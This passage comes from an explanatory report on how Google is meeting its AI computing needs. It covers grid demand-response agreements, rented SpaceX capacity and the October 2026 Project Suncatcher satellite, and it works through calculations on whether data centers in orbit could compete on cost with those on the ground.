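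The agreement with Indiana Michigan Power requires Google to cut consumption at certain AI data centers when high demand strains the regional grid, according to Bisnow. To reduce the power its chips draw, Google can postpone some model training and processing of large batches of files until other customers are using less, though it can't delay answers that people are waiting for.

This can get a data center connected sooner because utilities plan for the hours of highest demand. Suppose a utility has 400 MW to spare in those hours and Google wants to connect a 500 MW data center. If the data center always runs at full power, the utility has to find another 100 MW before it can serve the whole site, and a new plant or line could take years. If Google agrees to drop to 400 MW in those hours, the utility can connect the site with the capacity it already has.

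The cost to Google would be small. If the utility needed the reduction for 100 hours a year, the site would give up:

100 MW × 100 hours = 10,000 megawatt-hours

10,000 ÷ (500 MW × 8,760 hours) ≈ 0.2% of its yearly energy use

Waiting one more year for a full connection would mean losing far more computing than that. ITPro's *Google says it will pause AI data centers to help overloaded grids* quotes Michael Terrell, Google's head of advanced energy, as saying that demand response lets data centers "be interconnected more quickly". His claim is general and would be stronger if he had named a site that got power sooner.

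The method works only where the shortage is brief. It does much less for a site whose local line is full most of the year, and it can't replace a missing transformer. A data center that mostly answers users' requests also has less work to postpone than one that trains models.

By March 2026 Google had written 1 GW of demand response into its long-term contracts with US utilities, according to Terrell (2026), in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth*. Google could therefore reduce its demand by 1 GW, about 3% of what all US data centers drew in 2025, but demand response adds no new supply. *Google turns data centers into grid assets* lists three more utilities that had signed: Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy, which serves part of Michigan. None of the five utilities serves Texas, where state law already lets ERCOT order some large users to cut back in an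 emergency.

### Promises about bills and water

On March 4, 2026, Google signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep data center growth from raising other customers' bills. Corio wrote that Google would also create jobs and keep the grid reliable as it grew. Alphabet had already said, when it announced the Intersect purchase, that it was expanding energy efficiency and affordability programs in communities with data centers.

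Demand response supports the promise on bills. Data Centre Magazine's *The Role of Demand Response in Google’s 1GW Milestone* quotes Terrell's argument that utilities can cover peaks with existing resources, which should mean fewer plants and lines for customers to pay for. The saving depends on Google reducing its electricity use at peak hours and on regulators passing the benefit on to customers.

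In 2021 Google made its main pledge on water, which was to replenish by 2030 an average of 120% of the fresh water that its offices and data centers consume. A company-wide average gives limited reassurance to a town with one aquifer, or to neighbors who worry about their own supply, as they did in Indianapolis.

### Renting computers from SpaceX

In June 2026, a month after news of the launch talks, Google agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX in data centers on the ground that SpaceX had acquired through its merger with xAI. Google pays $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, along with processors, memory and other parts, according to *Musk says Google wants to rent more computing power from SpaceX* (Popa, 2026). The contract runs from October 2026 to June 2029.

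$920 million × 12 ≈ $11 billion a year

$920 million × 33 months ≈ $30 billion over the full term

The payments are a significant source of revenue for SpaceX. *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX* (Morales, 2026) reports that SpaceX's projected yearly revenue from data centers would exceed what it earned in 2025 from satellite internet, launches and AI combined. For Alphabet, the yearly payments of about $11 billion are between 5% and 6% of its planned capital spending for 2026.

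A similar deal gives a rough idea of how much power Google is renting. SpaceX agreed in May to supply the AI company Anthropic with 300 MW of capacity, containing 220,000 chips. If Google's chips draw about the same:

300 MW ÷ 220,000 chips ≈ 1.36 kW per chip, including cooling and other equipment

1.36 kW × 110,000 chips ≈ 150 MW

Newer chips tend to use more power, so the true figure could be higher. Even 150 MW is nearly twice the average for US data centers that opened in 2025.

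Google described the contract as short-term "bridge capacity" to meet demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents. The dates fit that description, since the chips were due about four months after the agreement, while a typical large data center takes about 35 months to plan and build. The contract lasts 33 months, so a data center Google started planning now could be ready at about the time the rental ends.

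Other evidence suggests that Google was short of capacity. S&P Global reported in July that Alphabet expected lower profit margins because it was supplementing its own computers with more expensive capacity from outside companies. Revenue at Google Cloud, which rents computing to businesses, was 82% higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and it more than doubled in the third. In October Pichai told analysts that customers had quickly taken up Google's new Gemini 4 Argon model despite capacity limits, Eastmoney reports. Google also rented Nvidia chips from SpaceX, even though it designs its own. SpaceX's chips were already in a building with power, and Google was apparently willing to accept another company's hardware to get them soon.

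Some of the shortage was Google's own choice, though. The company sells its TPUs to other businesses and held $10 billion of inventory at the end of June, up from $2.4 billion in December. Eastmoney attributes part of the pressure on Alphabet's cash to the inventory it is building for TPU sales. Google could have kept more of those chips if it had put its own computing needs first and had sites with enough power to run them.

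Google may also be less committed than the $30 billion total implies. Alphabet's filing mentions a short-term lease, signed in June, with $5.8 billion that it can't cancel. The other party isn't named. If it is SpaceX, the firm commitment covers only about six months of payments:

$5.8 billion ÷ $920 million ≈ 6.3 months

The match is uncertain because that lease was due to begin in the third quarter, but the SpaceX contract began in October, the first month of the fourth quarter.

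Google's stake in SpaceX gave it another reason to sign just before SpaceX's share sale. Alphabet recorded a $99 billion gain on its shareholdings in the second quarter, mostly from SpaceX and one private company. The $11 billion a year is modest next to that gain. But Anthropic signed a larger contract with SpaceX, worth nearly $45 billion over three years, so a shortage of computing capacity is enough to explain why a customer would pay these prices.

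On November 28 Musk wrote on X that "Google has expressed interest in renting more compute from us". He gave no amount or date, and Google did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Musk was promoting his own company's product, so the statement is weaker evidence than a signed contract. The claim is still plausible because Google's leases and guarantees were growing quickly.

The contract is weak evidence about Google's plans for orbit. Google is renting finished data centers on the ground from a company that also owns rockets, and it could have signed the same contract without Project Suncatcher. The deal may have made the two companies more comfortable working together, which could help with a launch agreement. But the rental ends in June 2029, several years before Google's researchers expect computing in orbit to become affordable, and Google would need more than 5,000 satellites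 with the power of a current Starlink to replace the rented capacity.

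## The October 2026 test satellite and the cost of computing in orbit

Google launched its first AI chips into orbit on October 1, 2026, on a SpaceX Falcon 9 from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) describes the flight, Transporter-18, as a rideshare, in which customers share space on one rocket. Google also began renting chips on the ground from SpaceX that month.

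The satellite is about the size of a refrigerator and carries four TPUs. It launched ahead of the two prototypes that Google had planned with Planet Labs for early 2027. Maxwell (2026), in *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*, reports that Google was able to launch sooner by fitting its chips into a ready-made Planet satellite, which it calls MVP. The two prototypes are still due to launch in 2027.

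The mission should last about a year. It will test whether the chips still work after the shaking of a launch, and how radiation and extreme temperatures affect them. Google has already tested for all three on the ground by shaking the satellite along three axes, putting chips in a proton beam, and running the cooling system in a vacuum chamber that simulates space. But Travis Beals, who leads the project, said in a statement that "some things can only be tested in space" (Korolov, 2026, *Google's first prototype satellite is going up*).

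The satellite's panels generate up to 1 kW, enough to run only one of the four TPUs at a time. Reports put each session at 15 or 20 minutes. Rojas attributes the time limit to heat, while *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes it to power. Both could be true, since a small satellite has little room for panels or radiators. The short sessions don't show that orbital data centers would have to keep stopping, because Planet didn't design this satellite around the chips.

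### First results

Google spent about three weeks checking the satellite's systems before running an AI model on it. On October 30, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite* (Beals, 2026) announced "the first-ever AI response from a data center class TPU in orbit." Gemma 4, one of Google's smaller open models, had written a haiku about being in space. Google sent the prompt as the satellite passed over a ground station and received the poem as the satellite flew over Svalbard, Norway. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the satellite was working normally.

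This is a first only for a "data center class TPU". Starcloud was running AI models on an Nvidia chip in orbit within weeks of its November 2025 launch, as TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* points out. A Chinese group of satellites has also run a model in orbit.

Beals called the mission "a very minimal test." The haiku shows that at least one chip survived the launch and can do useful work, but measurements of heat and radiation matter more, and Google had not published any by early November. Even a full year may not produce much data on radiation errors, because Google's ground tests implied only about nine silent errors a year for a chip that runs nonstop. One chip running in short sessions may produce only a few.

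The launch is also weak evidence of a larger deal with SpaceX, because any satellite owner can buy a place on a shared flight. On November 8, TechRadar still described Google as reportedly in talks about future launches and did not mention a signed contract.

### The break-even launch price

Launch prices largely determine whether computing in orbit could ever compete. Google's researchers put the break-even point near $200 per kilogram. To get there, they compared the cost of launching a satellite's power supply with the cost of buying the same power on the ground. Their best example was a Starlink satellite that weighs 575 kg, produces about 28 kW and lasts five years:

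575 kg × $200 ÷ (28 kW × 5 years) ≈ $820 per kW per year

US data centers pay between $570 and $3,000 per kW per year for electricity, so the two costs are roughly comparable. Because electricity costs vary so widely, a launch price of $200 is only a rough threshold. By the same formula, the break-even launch price is about $140 for data centers with the cheapest power and about $730 for those with the most expensive.

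Launch prices in 2026 were far higher. In May, Tom's Hardware put the lowest price a customer could expect at $3,400 per kilogram, for a customer that filled the whole rocket. SpaceX's list price for a shared flight was $7,000 per kilogram.

$3,400 ÷ $200 = 17

$7,000 ÷ $200 = 35

The investment firm ARK Invest estimates that SpaceX spends about $1,000 per kilogram on launches, according to *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That figure makes the gap look smaller, but it excludes the profit margin that customers also pay. Tom's Hardware cites a much higher estimate of SpaceX's own cost, about $2,700 per kilogram.

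The $200 figure also leaves out most of the cost of a data center. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues excluded chips because a company has to buy them wherever it puts them, and buildings because they are separate from power. They also left out the cost of building the satellites and say they did not attempt a full economic analysis.

Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, includes the satellites. A researcher at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, he estimates that an orbital data center would weigh 34 to 59 kg for each kilowatt that reaches the computers. The Starlink satellite in Google's example weighs only about 21 kg per kilowatt, but it doesn't have to cool racks of AI chips. Turyshev then asks how much a company could spend on orbit before it would do better to build on the ground, where he puts the infrastructure at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt:

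$10,000 ÷ 40 kg = $250 per kg

$40,000 ÷ 40 kg = $1,000 per kg

That money has to pay for both the launch and the satellite. In 2026, launch alone cost at least three times that amount. Turyshev's limit also doesn't yet account for the cost of ground links, operations or breakdowns.

*Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), by the research group Forethought, models the total cost of 1 GW of computing over five years. It assumes $25.6 billion of computer hardware in every case.

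| 1 GW for five years | Total cost |
|---|---|
| On the ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On the ground, with its own solar and gas power | $36.8 billion |
| In orbit, launched at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launched at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launched at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

In this model, computing in orbit becomes competitive at a launch price of about $100 per kilogram, half of Google's threshold. The two cheaper orbital cases also assume servers that are 17% and 54% lighter. Even the cheapest case costs only about 19% less than a data center on the grid, because the computers make up most of the cost in both places.

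### "Up to 100 times"

Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, gave a much more pessimistic estimate at a conference in Napa Valley, California, around the end of October. She said a data center in space could cost up to 100 times as much as one on the ground, according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial," she said. The Chinese news outlet 界面 (Jiemian) reports in *谷歌高管：太空数据中心成本最高或为地面设施100倍* (2026) that she also expected maintenance and upgrades to be harder in space.

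Corio's figure is an upper limit, and the published accounts don't explain how she arrived at it. Launch prices alone can't account for it. At 40 kg per kilowatt, a gigawatt of orbital computing would weigh 40,000 metric tons. Launching all of it at SpaceX's list price for shared flights, and adding Forethought's figure for the computers, gives:

40,000,000 kg × $7,000 = $280 billion

($280 billion + $25.6 billion) ÷ $37.6 billion ≈ 8 times the cost on the ground

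The rest would have to come from building, running and replacing the satellites. A factor of 100 is therefore more plausible for a few hand-built prototypes than for thousands of identical satellites. Corio may also have compared only power and infrastructure, without the chips.

Customers might pay somewhat more to get computing sooner. SpaceX's chief financial officer told investors in October that new computing capacity pays for itself in under a year at current rents, TechRadar reports. If a satellite lasts five years and rents stay that high, orbital capacity could cost nearly five times as much as capacity on the ground and still pay for itself. At 10 times the cost, payback would take about a decade, twice the satellite's life. Rents are also likely to fall as companies finish more data centers.

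Corio prefers data centers on the ground, which is unsurprising because her job is to power them. She said that the US has enough power and that the real bottlenecks are permits and grid connection studies. She blamed much of the local backlash on newer, less experienced developers. She also said Google pays in advance for grid upgrades in more than nine states and no longer uses nondisclosure agreements with local governments. That change would address one of the complaints in Indianapolis, where Google, an experienced developer, had concealed its involvement for months by using another company's name.

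### The case for cheaper launches

Advocates of orbital computing expect launch prices to fall quickly, and past prices give them some support. SpaceX's price per kilogram has dropped by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. Google's researchers start from the company's Falcon Heavy rocket, at $1,800 per kilogram and 400 tons launched, and project the same trend forward:

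$1,800 × 0.8 × 0.8 × … (about 10 doublings) ≈ $200

Ten doublings would require launching about 370,000 more tons. That would take roughly 1,800 flights of Starship, the much larger rocket that SpaceX is developing, or 180 a year until about 2035. If 72% less mass were launched, the price would still fall to about $300. The researchers acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the starting point, and a trend based on older rockets may not hold for Starship.

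The second argument is based on how Starship works. SpaceX throws away part of every Falcon 9, but it wants to reuse all of Starship. Forethought assumes that each rocket costs $90 million to build and carries 150 tons when SpaceX reuses it fully. If both stages fly 10 times, the cost is:

($9 million for the rocket + $5 million for the flight) ÷ 150,000 kg ≈ $93 per kg

With 25 flights, the cost falls to about $51. SpaceX has flown some Falcon boosters more than 30 times, so these flight counts are plausible for a booster. The upper stage is much harder to reuse because it returns from orbit at far higher speed and needs a heat shield that survives without expensive repairs. By early 2026 Starship had flown 11 times, and SpaceX had reused a booster but never an upper stage.

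The price Google would pay for launches also depends on SpaceX's profit margin. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that Starship launches could cost SpaceX about $60 per kilogram with tenfold reuse. At a 75% profit margin, the highest estimate they cite, customers would pay about $240 per kilogram.

### The size of 1 GW in orbit

Sunlight near Earth delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter, and a typical panel turns 22% of it into electricity, or about 300 watts. For 1 GW:

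1,000,000,000 W ÷ 300 W per m² ≈ 3.3 million m², or 3.3 km²

That is about 820 acres of panels, compared with the 468 acres that Google wanted to rezone in Indianapolis.

The radiators have to emit about the same amount of power as heat. The amount a surface emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. It also depends on emissivity, a measure of how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter, which has a value of 1. For a radiator at 60°C (333 kelvins) with an emissivity of 0.9, each side emits:

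0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 333⁴ ≈ 630 W per m²

A flat radiator that emits from both sides gets rid of about 1,260 watts per square meter.

1,000,000,000 W ÷ 1,260 W per m² ≈ 0.8 million m², or 0.8 km²

So the radiators need only about a quarter of the area of the panels. But this estimate ignores the heat that radiators absorb from the Sun and Earth, and a cooler radiator has to be bigger, about 1.3 km² at 20°C. Turyshev's more detailed estimate for 1 GW is 5.6 km² of panels and 2.5 km² of radiators. His panels are larger partly because they wear out and have to recharge batteries for when a satellite is in Earth's shadow.

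Researchers disagree about how serious the cooling problem is. Brookings doubts that the idea can work, partly because of a calculation that one orbital data center would need 2.15 million square feet (0.2 km²) of radiators. But by the simple formula above, that area could cool about 250 MW. Forethought considers cooling manageable and expects radiators to make up about 2% of the total cost if launches cost $100 per kilogram. Its estimate relies on lightweight carbon-fiber radiators that shed 13 times as much heat per kilogram as those on the International Space Station. No one has flown such radiators at this scale. Beals told reporters that the radiator is one of the heaviest parts of Google's test satellite.

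Turyshev calculates that 1 GW would take 10,000 satellites of 100 kW each, not counting spares. Maxwell reports that Google is considering a custom satellite about as long as a soccer field.

The weight is probably a bigger obstacle than the area:

40,000 tons ÷ 150 tons per Starship ≈ 270 launches

Because the satellites last about five years, SpaceX would then have to launch about 53 Starships a year to keep that gigawatt running.

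### Radiation, repairs and data links

Besides silent errors, Google's radiation tests produced memory errors that the chip detected but couldn't correct, and each of these stopped the program. At the dose Google expects in orbit, a chip would have three or four of them a year. That would be a minor problem for a chip that answers separate requests, but a training run on thousands of chips would stop many times a day unless engineers prevented this. Google also had to repeat some tests after discovering that the first setup had shielded the chips more than a satellite would.

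On the ground, a technician can replace a failed chip in minutes. In orbit it stays broken, and the panels and radiators that served it go to waste. Forethought assumes that 9% of the computing capacity fails each year:

0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62, so about 38% is gone after five years

A company would have to launch spare capacity from the start, as Google's researchers suggest, or accept losing computing capacity every year as chips fail. The failure rate comes from chips on the ground. It could be lower in orbit, where there is no dust or humidity, or higher because of radiation.

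Data links limit which jobs make sense in orbit. The fastest laser link between a satellite and the ground that Google's researchers cite carried 200 gigabits per second in a 2023 NASA test. Google's design needs about 50 times that between neighboring satellites. Clouds and turbulent air also interrupt laser beams to the ground. Forethought expects answering users' questions to suit orbit much better than training AI models, because it requires sending little data for the amount of computing involved.

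### What replaces zoning boards and utilities

A company that computes in orbit depends on a few federal agencies instead of zoning boards and utilities. The main ones are the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves launches. SpaceX has applied for up to a million satellites, about 50 times the number now in orbit, and Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, has applied for 51,600.

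One license can cover thousands of satellites, while every data center on the ground needs its own approvals. This makes approval faster for data centers in orbit as long as the agencies support them, as they have under the Trump administration. But a single refusal, or a new administration, could block all the satellites at once.

As of May 2026, the FAA allowed up to 145 Starship launches a year across all sites, fewer than the 180 in Google's price projection.

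145 launches × 150 tons ÷ 40,000 tons per GW ≈ 0.5 GW a year

If the satellites last five years, their total power could not exceed about 2.7 GW under the FAA's current limit, less than a tenth of what US data centers drew in 2025. Forethought thinks the FAA will probably raise the limit.

More launches would mean more disturbance for people who live near launch sites. Keeping 31 GW in orbit, as much as all US data centers drew in 2025, would take more than 1,600 Starship launches a year, or four to five a day. There are far fewer launch sites than data centers, so fewer people would be affected, but each would face much more disturbance. Forethought warns that this increase could provoke new political opposition. Researchers have also questioned whether clean solar power in orbit would make up for the pollution from launching so many satellites and burning them up afterward.

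Astronomers object to the satellites, and Brookings reports warnings that a million of them would ruin the night sky. The satellites would be hard to avoid because those in the sunniest orbits stay lit while the sky below is dark enough to observe.

Those orbits are also among the most crowded with debris. So far the danger to any one satellite has been small. Forethought found no confirmed failure from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of Starlink flights, although the satellites make more than 300,000 avoidance maneuvers a year. The greater risk is a chain reaction, in which fragments from each collision cause more collisions and could make an orbit unusable for everyone. Google's design adds another risk because its satellites would fly so close together.

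Finally, Google would depend heavily on SpaceX. Forethought considers Starship the only rocket on course to make orbital data centers affordable. Blue Origin's New Glenn carries less than a third as much, and China's comparable rocket isn't due to fly until 2030 at the earliest. A company that dislikes one utility's terms can build a data center in another utility's territory, but for some years it might have only one supplier for reaching orbit, which is also a competitor. Google's stake in SpaceX would give it some of the profit but wouldn't guarantee it a place on a rocket.

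### When orbit could compete

Even people with a direct interest in orbital computing disagree by more than 15 years about when it will be cheaper than computing on the ground. Musk said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years "at the latest." Bezos expects orbit to become cheaper "in the next couple of decades," The Space Review reports. Beals told NPR on the day of the launch that he didn't expect that to happen within five years.

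| Forecast | When orbit could compete on cost |
|---|---|
| Musk | By early 2029 |
| Forethought | 2029 to 2031, if Starship stays on schedule |
| Beals | After October 2031 |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Around 2035 |
| Bezos | By about 2045 |

Musk has the most to gain from an early date, and SpaceX warned investors in the filing for its share sale that orbital data centers might never be commercially viable. Google's dates are more credible because the people giving them are asking for patience.

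The mid-Atlantic grid is short of its reserve target for the year that starts in June 2027. The main makers of transformers and turbines have sold out until about 2029 or 2030, and the local refusals of 2026 should have their greatest effect in 2028 and 2029. Only Musk forecasts affordable orbital computing within that period. The longest waits for a grid connection, however, are 7 to 10 years, which extends into the mid-2030s.

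Even at a competitive price, orbital data centers would not add much capacity right away. In Forethought's slow scenario, SpaceX has Starship flying regularly by mid-2030 and puts about 4 GW of computing in orbit in 2031. In the fast scenario, up to 100 GW is running by the end of 2030, enough to relieve the grid. But that would require more than 10,000 Starship launches in a year, about 70 times the FAA's limit, and SpaceX had not yet reused a Starship upper stage when Forethought made the forecast.
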